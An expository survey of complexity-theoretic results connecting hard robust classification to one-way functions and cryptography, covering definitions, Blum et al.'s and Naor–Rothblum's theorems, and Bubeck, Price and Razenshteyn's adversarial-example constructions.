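# Win-win theorems linking hard robust classification to cryptography

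## Robust classification and one-way functions: the definitions

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and an image classifier uses a photograph's pixel values to label it "cat" or "dog". A classifier can be right on nearly every naturally occurring input and still fail when somebody changes an input on purpose. For example, a filter trained to treat the word "prize" as a sign of spam may let the same message through if the sender writes "pr1ze", though a human reader hardly notices the difference. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, trace the first such attacks to spam filtering and malware detection; attacks on image classifiers and voice recognition came later.

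A robust classifier withstands small malicious changes to its input. For some tasks, a robust classifier exists but nobody knows a fast way to learn one from data. Win-win theorems show that if a task has a robust classifier, there must be an efficient method for learning one, a cryptographic tool, or both. In the best-known of these theorems, which Degwekar and colleagues proved in 2019, the tool is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

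### Ordinary and robust error

A classification task is a pair of probability distributions, D0 and D1, over the same set of inputs. The inputs are usually strings of n bits. D0 might be the distribution of legitimate emails and D1 the distribution of spam. To test a classifier h, toss a fair coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, draw a sample x from the distribution D_b, and give x to h, whose output should be b. The ordinary error of h is its chance of getting this wrong:

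ordinary error = Pr[ h(x) ≠ b ]

Robust error needs a measure of distance between inputs. For bit strings the usual choice is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. Fix an allowed distance ε. Now h fails on x if it fails anywhere in the neighbourhood of x:

robust error = Pr[ some x′ within distance ε of x has h(x′) ≠ b ]

Robust error is never smaller than ordinary error, because x lies within distance ε of itself, but it can be much larger. One example uses six-bit strings in which the first bit equals b and the other five are copies of b, each flipped independently with probability 1/10. One classifier outputs the first bit, and another outputs the majority of the other five.

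| Classifier | ordinary error (ε = 0) | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of the other five | 0.9% | 8.1% | 41% | 100% |

The first-bit rule is always right on untouched samples, but an attacker can always make it wrong by flipping that bit. The majority rule is wrong only if at least three of its five bits are wrong. An attacker who may flip one bit can make it fail whenever two or more are already wrong by chance, which happens 8.1% of the time. Using fifteen noisy copies instead of five lowers the majority rule's robust error at ε = 1 to about 0.03%. An error-correcting code uses redundancy more efficiently, encoding a message so that it can be recovered after a bounded number of changes.

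Degwekar and colleagues call a classifier ε-robust if, for each of the two distributions, there is at least a 0.99 probability that it correctly classifies every point within distance ε of a random sample. The majority of five is a good ordinary classifier but is not robust by this definition, even at distance 1.

The same paper defines the correct answer for x′ in two ways. Its introduction compares h(x′) with the true label of the changed point x′, while its formal definition compares h(x′) with the label of the original x. The two versions agree as long as small changes never turn a real member of one class into a real member of the other. Under the formal version, used above, if a sample of D0 and a sample of D1 lie within 2ε of each other, some string midway is within ε of both, and no classifier can be right about that string for both. So a robust classifier can exist only if typical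 samples of the two classes are more than 2ε apart.

Robust error also does not measure how hard it is to find the damaging x′. An attacker here is an algorithm that takes x and outputs a changed input within distance ε, meant to make the classifier fail. Degwekar and colleagues argue that damaging inputs are not a concern if no fast algorithm can find them, and their definition of a hard task includes a fast attacker.

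A learner is an algorithm that receives samples from D0 and D1 and outputs a classifier. Even if a robust classifier exists, there may be no learner that can find it in reasonable time, and the win-win theorems are about this situation.

### What a fast test can tell apart

"Reasonable time" standardly means polynomial time. An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial nᶜ in the input length n, and it may use randomness. Goldwasser, Moraitaki and Pulling (2026), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, pair this with a definition of chances too small to matter. A quantity is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not, even though 1/n¹⁰⁰ is the smaller of the two until n reaches about a thousand. The two definitions fit together because an efficient algorithm can repeat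 an attempt only polynomially many times, and a polynomial times a negligible chance is still negligible. Degwekar and colleagues warn that polynomial time is a crude proxy for what a real computer can do, and theorems in this area share that limitation.

A distribution is samplable if an efficient algorithm can turn random bits into samples from it. Sampling is often easy even when a closely related problem is hard. For example, an algorithm can generate a large number together with its two prime factors by picking the primes and multiplying them. Recovering the primes from the product is the factoring problem, and nobody has published an efficient method for solving it on ordinary computers.

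A test for two distributions X0 and X1 is any procedure that looks at a sample and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the gap between its probability of accepting a sample from X0 and its probability of accepting one from X1. The statistical distance between X0 and X1 (also called total variation distance) is the largest advantage that any test achieves, however slow. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no sample in common. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. A test with advantage δ gives a classifier that is right with probability (1 + δ)/2, so the statistical distance between D0 and D1 determines the lowest ordinary error that any classifier could reach on the task.

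Computational indistinguishability keeps the same gap and shrinks the set of tests. X0 and X1 are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage. (Strictly this concerns a whole sequence of pairs, one for each n, because "negligible" has no meaning at a single length.)

Two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible and still be computationally indistinguishable, at least if secure cryptography exists. The standard example uses a pseudorandom generator, which is an efficient, deterministic function G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose G turns n bits into 2n bits. Let X0 be the distribution of G's output on a uniformly random seed, and let X1 be the uniform distribution on strings of length 2n. There are only 2ⁿ seeds, so G can output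 at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. A test that accepts exactly these outputs accepts every sample from X0 but accepts a sample from X1 with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the statistical distance between X0 and X1 is at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

But the obvious way to run this test is to try all the seeds, which for n = 128 would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion seeds a second. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Anyone can sample both distributions quickly, by running G on a random seed for one and tossing 2n coins for the other. Telling them apart is a classification task with a nearly perfect classifier, but no efficient classifier does noticeably better than guessing.

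### One-way functions and what follows from them

A function f is one-way if an efficient algorithm computes it but no efficient algorithm inverts it with more than negligible probability. The inverter receives f(x) for a uniformly random x and succeeds if it outputs any x′ with f(x′) = f(x). If it had to find the original x, the function that sends every input to 0 would count as one-way, because its output contains no information about x.

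Goldwasser and colleagues list several candidates. One, due to Michael Rabin, squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by N, where N is the product of two large primes. Suppose N = 77 and x = 9, which are small enough to check by hand. The square is 81, and the remainder is 4. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave remainder 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. Rabin showed that inverting this function is as hard as factoring N, and the example shows why. Suppose Alice has a fast inverter and wants to factor 77. She picks x at random, say 9, and gives the inverter 4. The inverter receives only the 4, so its answer doesn't depend on which of the four roots she picked, and half the time she gets back 2 or 75. If it is 2, she computes 9 − 2 = 7, which is a factor of 77. If it is 75, she computes 75 − 9 = 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Inversion is easy for anyone who already knows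 the two primes. Secret side information of this kind is called a trapdoor.

A one-way function must be hard to invert on random inputs, which is a stronger requirement than the worst-case hardness taught in a first course on algorithms. In subset sum, another candidate on the list, one is given n random numbers and the total of some of them and must find a subset with that total. Subset sum is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for all its instances would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. But NP-completeness concerns only the worst instances and leaves open whether random ones are hard.

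The last cryptographic object is the pseudorandom function, a family of efficiently computable functions F_k, one for each secret key k. An efficient algorithm that can query the function at any inputs must be unable to distinguish F_k, for a random k, from a function whose values were all chosen by coin toss. There are far fewer keys than possible functions. For example, with 10-bit keys and inputs and one-bit outputs, there are 1,024 keys and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions.

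One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and pseudorandom functions stand or fall together:

- From a one-way function to a generator. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby proved that any one-way function yields a pseudorandom generator. It is a hard theorem. The proof is much easier if f is also one-to-one and preserves length: apply f over and over to a seed, and at each step output a single bit which is easy to compute from the current value but which no efficient algorithm can predict from the next one.
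- From a generator to a pseudorandom function. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali gave the construction in 1986. Start from the key k and apply a generator that doubles length. Keep the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then repeat with the next bit. An input of 128 bits costs 128 calls to the generator.
- Back again. The values of F_k at 2n fixed inputs, written in a row, form the output of a generator with seed k. And a generator G that doubles length is already one-way. Given an inverter for G, one could test a string y by asking for a seed and checking that it really produces y. The test would accept outputs of G as often as the inverter succeeds and random strings almost never, which contradicts the definition of a generator.

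Ordinary secret-key encryption and digital signatures also follow from one-way functions. Public-key encryption, where anybody can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt, is not known to follow from them. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Minimal Quantum Cryptography* (2025) points out that the security of almost every cryptographic scheme implies that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers therefore call them the minimal assumption.

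Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Checking a proposed preimage takes only one evaluation of f, so a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. But a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to give a one-way function, since the hard instances might be too rare to turn up at random.

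AI systems have recently produced results close to this question. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his colleagues had regarded this problem as a warm-up since the late 1970s. P versus NP was still open at the end of that month, and according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), no AI system had publicly broken a widely used form of encryption. Even such a break would not necessarily refute the assumption that one-way functions exist, because it would rule out only one candidate.

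### The logical form of a win-win theorem

A classification task is hard if a robust classifier exists but no efficient learner finds one. A win-win theorem proves that if a task is hard in this sense, then one-way functions exist. Equivalently, if one-way functions don't exist, then either the task has no robust classifier or an efficient learner finds one. So for a task known to have a robust classifier, either one-way functions exist, which benefits cryptography, or an efficient learner finds a robust classifier, which benefits machine learning. Degwekar and colleagues use a stricter definition of hardness, in which one fast attacker, fixed in advance, defeats every efficient learner. Their theorem therefore implies less if one-way functions don't exist, only that for each such attacker, some efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing on the inputs the attacker has changed.

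The implication runs in one direction. The existence of one-way functions does not make any particular task hard, and getting hard tasks from them takes a separate construction. If a function is not one-way, some efficient inverter succeeds noticeably often at infinitely many input lengths, but perhaps not at every length, and a learner built from that inverter has the same limitation. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives the usual remedy, the weaker notion of an infinitely-often one-way function, which must be hard to invert only at infinitely many lengths. If not even these exist, the inverter works at every sufficiently large length.

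The second reading sounds rather empty as a statement about all of cryptography, since most cryptographers think its premise is false. It has more content for a single task. The proof of a win-win theorem normally builds a specific function from the task's distributions and the attacker, and shows that an algorithm for inverting this function could be used to classify the inputs that the attacker has changed. Anyone who claims that a task is hard in the theorem's sense is therefore also claiming that this function, built from emails or photographs and a method for altering them, is one-way.

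## 1989 to 2006: cryptography from problems that cannot be learned

Learning theorists and cryptographers connected their subjects well before anyone asked about robustness. Secure cryptography makes some functions impossible to learn efficiently, and certain hard learning problems yield cryptography. The second implication leads to a lemma about pairs of distributions that no efficient test can distinguish. The win-win theorems for robust classification depend on this lemma.

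### Why cryptography makes learning hard

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model of learning from examples in 1984. An unknown function f labels each input 0 or 1. The learner knows only that f belongs to a given class, such as the functions that a short formula can express. It receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and outputs a hypothesis h. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, h disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same distribution (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). It must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs.

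Some hardness results in this model assume only that P ≠ NP, but they apply only to learners whose hypotheses have a prescribed form, so a learner might avoid them by writing its hypothesis some other way. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Valiant proved hardness results that hold whatever form the hypothesis takes. Servedio credits them with the first such results. Their proofs need the stronger assumption that certain problems are hard on typical instances and not only on the worst ones.

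Pseudorandom functions give the simplest illustration of why such an assumption is enough. Suppose a learner sees the one-bit values of F_k at m random n-bit inputs, predicts the value at a fresh random input, and is right 60% of the time. This learner can be used to test an unknown function g. The test gives the learner examples of g, asks for a prediction at a fresh input, and accepts if the prediction matches g. It accepts F_k 60% of the time. If coin tosses determined all the values of g, the examples would carry no information about the value at a new input, and the test would accept only half the time (apart from a chance of at most m/2ⁿ that the new input repeats an old one). The definition of a pseudorandom function rules out this advantage of 0.1. The definition also lets the test choose its own inputs, so a learner that can request the value of F_k at any input does no better. Impagliazzo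 and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, attribute this observation to a 1988 paper by Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth. Kearns and Valiant's results concern much simpler functions: Boolean formulae, and finite automata, which read their input once with a fixed amount of memory.

### Cryptography from hard learning problems

By 1993, almost every hardness result that applied to all forms of hypothesis relied on a cryptographic construction. This led Blum, Furst and colleagues, in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, to ask whether the cryptography was necessary, and whether one could instead build cryptography from a hard learning problem.

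Hardness in Valiant's model is too weak a starting point for cryptography. It means only that every efficient learner fails on some function in the class. Such a learner might still learn every function when n is even, and all but a few when n is odd. A cipher that used these functions as keys would be useless, because a random key would almost always be easy to break.

So Blum and colleagues switched to an average-case model. The function f is drawn from one known distribution and the inputs from another. The learner receives m labelled examples, with m polynomial in n, and one unlabelled test input. The class is ε-predictable on average if some efficient learner labels the test input correctly with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of f, the examples and the test input. The learner needs to achieve this only for infinitely many n. This weaker requirement makes the hardness assumption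 stronger, because if a class is not predictable, each efficient learner must fall short of that probability at every sufficiently large n, just as each efficient inverter must fail on an ordinary one-way function.

They call a class weakly predictable if some learner beats guessing by 1/q(n) for some polynomial q, and strongly predictable if, for every polynomial q, some learner has error at most 1/q(n). Their theorems also require efficient algorithms for choosing f, choosing inputs and computing f(x).

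| What no efficient learner can do | What follows |
|---|---|
| Predict weakly | A pseudorandom generator, and secret-key encryption that withstands an attacker who can have messages of its choice encrypted |
| Predict weakly, even with values of f at inputs of its choice | A generator with much greater stretch, and encryption that also withstands an attacker who can have ciphertexts decrypted |
| Predict strongly | A one-way function |

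The secret key of the encryption scheme is f. To send a bit b, Alice draws inputs until she finds an x with f(x) = b, and sends that x. Bob applies f to x to recover b. An eavesdropper who can guess b has predicted the label of a random example.

The one-way function takes as its input the random bits that choose f and x₁, …, x_m, and it outputs the examples with their labels. An inverter for it can be used as a learner. Given labelled examples, it returns the description of some function f′ that agrees with f on all of them. f′ need not be f, but a counting argument shows that it is good enough. Suppose that every function in the class has a 100-bit description, so that there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them. A function that disagrees with f on more than 10% of inputs agrees with it on all m random examples with probability below 0.9ᵐ. With 680 examples, 2¹⁰⁰ × 0.9⁶⁸⁰ is below 0.1, so the chance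 that even one such function matches all the labels is less than 10%. If the inverter succeeds 90% of the time, the prediction f′(x) on a new input is therefore right at least 70% of the time. So if no efficient learner gets its error down to 30%, every efficient inverter fails at least 10% of the time.

This is a weak one-way function, because the definition Blum and colleagues use requires only that every inverter fail with probability at least 1/q(n). Running many independent copies side by side turns it into a one-way function in the usual sense. General theorems would then give a generator and a cipher, but the direct constructions keep more of the original functions' simplicity and, in particular, allow more of the computation to run in parallel.

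The paper gives a candidate for a hard class of functions. Each function is defined by two disjoint random sets of log n positions in an n-bit string. It outputs 1 if the parity of the bits in one set (1 if the number of ones is odd) differs from the majority of the bits in the other. For n = 1,024, the function depends on only 20 bits, but there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose the two sets. In 1993 no known method predicted such functions from random examples even slightly better than guessing. A learner that can ask for the function's values at chosen inputs can easily find the relevant bits, so this class could support only the entries in the table that don't allow such questions.

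Learning parity with noise (LPN) became a much more important candidate. The secret is a set S of positions. Each example is a uniformly random n-bit string x, labeled with the parity of its bits in S, but each label is flipped with some constant probability η below 1/2. If no labels were flipped, solving linear equations would recover S from slightly more than n examples. With noise, recovering S requires decoding a random linear code from a corrupted codeword, which is a long-standing open problem. Blum and colleagues assume only that no efficient algorithm recovers every S, and prove that the noisy examples are then pseudorandom.

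Their proof turns a slight ability to predict labels into a way of finding S. It tests whether S contains position i by replacing bit i of every example with a fresh random bit. If i is not in S, the predictor still beats guessing, because the labels don't depend on that bit. If i is in S, the labels no longer have any relation to the inputs, so no predictor can beat guessing. Checking every position reveals the whole set. A predictor that works only for an average S is enough, because adding the parity over a random set S′ to each label makes the secret uniformly random. For this class, worst-case hardness over the secrets therefore does imply average-case hardness.

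The resulting generator stretches its seed because the noise is compressible. At η = 0.1, each label adds one output bit, but its noise requires only about 0.47 seed bits. Describing S takes another 1,000 seed bits when n = 1,000, so the output is longer than the seed from 1,884 labels onwards.

### From an EFID pair to a one-way function

Two distributions X0 and X1 form an EFID pair if they are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart (their statistical distance Δ is at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p) and computationally indistinguishable. The output distribution of a pseudorandom generator and the uniform distribution form such a pair, so one-way functions give EFID pairs. Oded Goldreich proved the converse in 1990: every EFID pair gives a one-way function. Naor and Rothblum gave a simpler proof of a sharper result in *Learning to Impersonate* (2006).

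The candidate function f takes a bit b and random coins r, and outputs the sample that the algorithm for X_b produces from r. If f is not one-way, an efficient inverter can take a sample x and find some pair (b′, r′) that produces x. But b′ may not indicate which source is more likely to have produced x. For example, even if X0 produces x a hundred times as often as X1, an inverter can return b′ = 1 whenever possible and still invert f correctly.

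The proof needs a random preimage of x, with every preimage equally likely. A function is called distributionally one-way if sampling such a preimage is hard. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that, for every efficient algorithm M, the statistical distance between the pairs (input, f(input)) and (M(f(input)), f(input)) is at least 1/nᶜ. Every one-way function has this property, but a function can have it and still be easy to invert in the ordinary sense. Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989 that if a distributionally one-way function exists, so does an ordinary one-way function.

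Such a conversion works by attaching random labels to the preimages. If x has 1,024 preimages, a random hash function can give each of them a 10-bit label. The task is then to find a preimage of x with a randomly chosen label. On average one preimage has that label, and each of the 1,024 is equally likely to have it. The enlarged function outputs x, the hash function and the chosen label, so an inverter for it can be made to return a nearly random preimage of x. The right label length depends on the number of preimages, which is generally unknown. Impagliazzo and Levin, who use the same device for a related purpose, guess the length, since there are only n possibilities.

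So if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can return nearly random preimages of f. Assume for a moment that they are perfectly random. Write p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities that X0 and X1 give to x. If b came from a fair coin, then after seeing x the probability that b = 0 (its posterior probability) is

q = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

A random preimage of x has b′ = 0 with exactly this probability. Given x, then, b and b′ are independent draws from the same distribution, and they agree with probability

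q² + (1 − q)² = 1/2 + d²/2, where d = |p₀ − p₁| / (p₀ + p₁)

The sample x turns up with probability (p₀ + p₁)/2. Averaging d over x cancels the denominator and leaves half the sum of |p₀ − p₁| over all x, which is the statistical distance Δ. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so the average of d² is at least Δ². It follows that

Pr[ b′ = b ] ≥ 1/2 + Δ²/2

For example, Δ = 0.1 for a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The value of d is 1/11 after heads and 1/9 after tails. The exact probability of agreement is about 0.50505, and the bound gives 0.505.

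A test that outputs b′ has an advantage of twice its accuracy minus one, which is at least Δ². A real inverter returns preimages that are only close to random, but the same result of Impagliazzo and Luby can bring the error below any chosen inverse polynomial. An error of Δ²/4 still leaves an advantage of at least Δ²/2. Since Δ is at least 1/p(n), this advantage is not negligible, so X0 and X1 are not computationally indistinguishable. If they are an EFID pair, then, f must be distributionally one-way, so one-way functions exist. Degwekar and colleagues later applied this lemma to samples that an attacker has changed.

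### What repeated draws add

An advantage of Δ² is enough for the lemma, but it can be far below the best possible, which is Δ. The loss comes from guessing at random according to the posterior instead of always choosing the likelier answer. If the posterior for b = 0 is 0.6, a single draw is right with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, whereas always answering 0 is right with probability 0.6. The test has no direct access to the posterior, but it can draw many preimages of the same x and take a majority vote. With 101 draws, the vote favours 0 about 98% of the time, and the accuracy rises to about 0.596. When the posterior is nearly even, the vote can easily go the wrong way, but little is lost because even the best answer is hardly better than a random guess.

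Naor and Rothblum use this vote to prove that one-way functions exist if and only if some pair of samplable distributions has statistical distance ε but no efficient test distinguishes them with advantage ε minus some inverse polynomial. They motivate the theorem with a pair at distance 1/2 that no efficient test distinguishes with advantage 1/100, a case that Goldreich's theorem does not settle. A single draw is enough for that case, because Δ² is 1/4, which exceeds 1/100. The vote is needed for narrower gaps. If the distance is 1/2 and the best efficient tests reach advantage 0.4, a single draw gives no contradiction, but the vote still yields a one-way function.

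### Learning to impersonate

The lemma concerns two distributions that anyone can sample. A learner often has a harder task, because the source of its data depends on something it cannot see. Naor and Rothblum study this through an example of impersonation. Alice and Bob share a secret, which Alice uses to recognise Bob. Naor and Rothblum ask how long Eve must watch Bob's messages before she can produce a next message that Alice would accept as his.

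In their model, one algorithm chooses an initial secret state s₀ and an initial public state. A second algorithm then runs repeatedly, each time using fresh coins to update both states. Eve knows the code of both algorithms and sees every public state, but not the secrets or the coins. She chooses when to stop, then describes a distribution for the next public state. She succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, her distribution is within statistical distance ε of the one Alice would expect given s₀ and the public history.

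This definition requires Eve to choose when to stop because the source may repeat one fixed message for a thousand rounds and only then begin to use its secret. It compares her with an observer who knows the initial secret, not the current one, because the source might toss some coins, store the result in its secret state and publish it in the next round, which no outsider could predict.

If Eve has unlimited computing power, she can always succeed. Suppose there are 1,024 possible secrets, and each message is a single bit determined by the secret and the round number. If nearly all the secrets that fit the history give the same next bit, Eve can predict it. If they split evenly, the next message eliminates half of them, and ten such rounds are enough to identify the secret. Naor and Rothblum prove a general version of this for sources with random messages. As long as the remaining secrets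 lead to substantially different predictions, the next message lowers the expected entropy of the secret (its remaining uncertainty, in bits) by at least ε²δ/32. With N possible initial secrets, Eve needs at most on the order of log N / (ε²δ²) observations.

The bound does not limit Eve's running time, which may be exponential. If one-way functions exist, she cannot always avoid this, because the source can keep the seed of a pseudorandom generator as its secret and publish the generator's output piece by piece. If they do not exist, Eve can use efficient random inversion. She inverts the function that maps all the coins the source has used to the public history, which gives her a random set of coins that could have produced the history she observed. Running the source on those coins gives a candidate for the initial secret, drawn with its posterior probability. Running it one more step with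 fresh coins gives a plausible next message.

To know when she can stop, Eve also has to check whether most candidate secrets predict roughly the same thing. Naor and Rothblum reuse the argument behind the EFID lemma for this check. They define a function in which a bit b decides whether the next message comes from one candidate's prediction or from the average over all candidates. Eve guesses b by random inversion and measures how often she is right. If the two distributions are ε/2 apart, the single-draw bound gives her an accuracy of at least 1/2 + ε²/8 (the paper works with the weaker ε²/16). If they are within ε²/36 of each other, her accuracy is at most 1/2 + ε²/36. Enough repetitions separate these two cases, but the test may give either answer for distances in between. The efficient Eve therefore needs more observations, with ε⁴ in place of ε² in the bound.

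Their theorem is that infinitely-often one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient source is hard to learn with that many observations.

### Why a hidden state matters

A classification task with a secret key shows why a history is needed, and not just a single sample. Suppose F_k is a pseudorandom function with a 10-bit key k and one-bit values. D0 produces pairs (x, F_k(x)) and D1 produces pairs (x, 1 − F_k(x)), with x random in both. For any fixed k, the two distributions have no pair in common, so classifying a pair is trivial for anyone who knows k. Without k, a single unlabelled pair could belong to either class, since about half of the 1,024 keys would put it in each. Once the two distributions are averaged over the keys, the statistical distance between them is close to zero. A random preimage of that single pair comes with a random key, and its bit b′ is about equally likely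 to be 0 or 1.

Labelled samples change this because each one reveals a value of F_k, which a wrong key matches about half the time. After 20 samples, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is about 1,023/2²⁰, or 0.001. If the function being inverted outputs these 20 samples together with the unlabelled pair, random inversion almost certainly returns the right key, and therefore the right label. The function must therefore generate everything the learner sees from one secret, as the one-way function of Blum and colleagues does. Their secret stays fixed, while Naor and Rothblum's result also covers sources whose behaviour changes depending on what they have done before.

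Eve already knows the code of the source, so she does not have to discover it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call learning "white-box" when the learner has the code that generates its examples. Someone who trains a classifier on photographs has no such code. But the code can be treated as another part of the secret, as Impagliazzo and Levin in effect did in 1990. They consider a universal computer that reads random bits as a program and runs it for at most T steps. Because the bits are random, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient algorithm can estimate how likely this computer is to produce the data seen so far, for typical data from any source that runs within the time limit. The algorithm can then predict what comes next by comparing its estimates for each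 possible continuation.

If the source has no randomness, a predictor can keep its mistakes to at most L, where L is the length of the source's program in bits. It weights each program by its probability and always predicts the bit with more weight behind it. Every mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, which starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻ᴸ, the weight of the true program. A source with a 1,000-bit program would therefore cause at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it ran within the time limit. Impagliazzo and Levin also proved the converse, that one-way functions make this kind of universal prediction infeasible. They wrote that any given level of technology is "capable of either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both".

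## 2018 to 2019: tasks on which only robust learning is hard

Kearns and Valiant's functions are hard to learn even if nobody tampers with the inputs. On images, ordinary learning works very well and only robust learning fails. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) illustrate this in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Ordinary classifiers were right on more than 95% of them, but the best defended classifier was right on less than half when an attacker could change each colour value by about 1% of its range. They then built an artificial task with the same pattern, on which a robust classifier exists but no learner of a common type can find it quickly. Over the next sixteen months, other researchers built simpler tasks of this sort and based their hardness on cryptographic assumptions.

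### Five explanations for fragile classifiers

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possible reasons why every known learner produced fragile classifiers. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Degwekar and colleagues put the cases in order as five possible "worlds":

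- No robust classifier exists.
- Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are slow.
- A fast robust classifier exists, but finding one takes too many examples.
- A fast robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples would identify it, but the computation takes too long.
- An efficient learner exists, though perhaps nobody has discovered it yet.

Different tasks can fall under different headings. People classify photographs quickly, and small changes seldom fool them, which is evidence against the first two headings for that task. The win-win theorems are mainly about the fourth, where the only obstacle is computational.

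### How many examples a robust learner needs

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also argue that a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. In their setting the learner knows a family of possible pairs (D0, D1), but not which pair produces its data. Each pair has a classifier with robust error at most δ, and M classifiers are enough to cover the whole family. The learner tries all M on its samples, checks the entire neighbourhood of each sample, and keeps the classifier that fails least often. Its robust error is then at most δ + δ′ (with probability at least 2/3) if the number of samples from each class is at least a constant times

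(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log M

The number of samples stays small because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the counting argument of Blum and colleagues. If each candidate has a 1,000-bit description and one of them never fails, then with 13,700 samples from each class, the chance that any candidate with robust error above 5% on some class shows no failures is below 0.01%. However, the learner may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, so the theorem gives no useful bound on its running time.

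For an infinite family, a finite set of pairs must approximate all the others. If a neural network with w weights and ℓ layers can roughly generate the data of each class, log M grows about as fast as w times ℓ. Robust learning can still need more examples than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had described two clouds of points in d dimensions for which one example is enough for ordinary learning, while robust learning takes at least on the order of √d. For the same family, the theorem shows that a number of examples proportional to d is enough for robust learning.

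This conclusion depends on comparing h(x′) with the label of the original x. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) prefer to compare it with the true label of x′. Under that definition, even unlimited examples may not be enough. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are equal in all the data. The examples then can't show which bit determines the label. If an attacker flips one of the two bits, the two rules disagree on the resulting input, so any classifier is wrong about it under one of them. The paper proves that if the data may come from any distribution, a polynomial number of examples is enough only for trivial classes of at most two functions.

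Even uniformly random data can cause this problem. Let the true label be 1 if forty particular bits are all 1. About one random string in 10¹² satisfies this, so practically every training example has label 0 and doesn't show which forty bits matter. But about half of those bits are already 1 in a typical string, and an attacker can make the label 1 by flipping the other twenty or so. Under the definition that uses the label of x, neither example shows a shortage of data, because no robust classifier exists in the two-bit example and a classifier that always outputs 0 is almost perfect in the forty-bit example.

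### A lower bound for statistical queries

A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier would settle questions like P versus NP, so Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn restrict the learner to Kearns's statistical query model. The learner chooses a function ψ with values between 0 and 1 and receives the averages of ψ over D0 and over D1, each with an error of at most τ. It never sees individual samples. An ordinary learner could estimate such an average from about 1/τ² samples. Many standard methods fit the model, including logistic regression and gradient descent for neural networks.

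The task starts from two distributions on the number line that have no values in common. The first takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. The second takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each. For both, the average of x is 0, the average of x² is 1 and the average of x³ is 0, exactly as for a standard Gaussian (bell curve). The average of x⁴ differs, at 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Every value of one distribution is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. With more points, placed at the roots of consecutive Hermite polynomials, the averages can be made to agree for as many powers as desired, though the gap between the values shrinks. The construction then adds a little Gaussian noise to each point.

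The construction uses k hidden directions in d-dimensional space, all at right angles to one another. Along each hidden direction, D0 follows one of the blurred distributions and D1 follows the other. Both are Gaussian along the remaining directions. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify a sample by measuring it along each one and taking a vote, and small changes to the sample don't affect the result. Without that knowledge, a learner gets almost the same answer to nearly every query for D0, D1 and a plain Gaussian. A statistical query learner therefore needs at least 2 to the power dᶜ queries, for some constant c > 0, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

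So far this task is hard for every learner in the model, robust or not. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn make ordinary learning easy by adding one coordinate, which is 0 for samples of D0 and a small number ρ for samples of D1. A linear rule can then separate the classes perfectly, but an attacker who is allowed to move a sample by more than ρ can erase the difference. Most of the later tasks use this trick.

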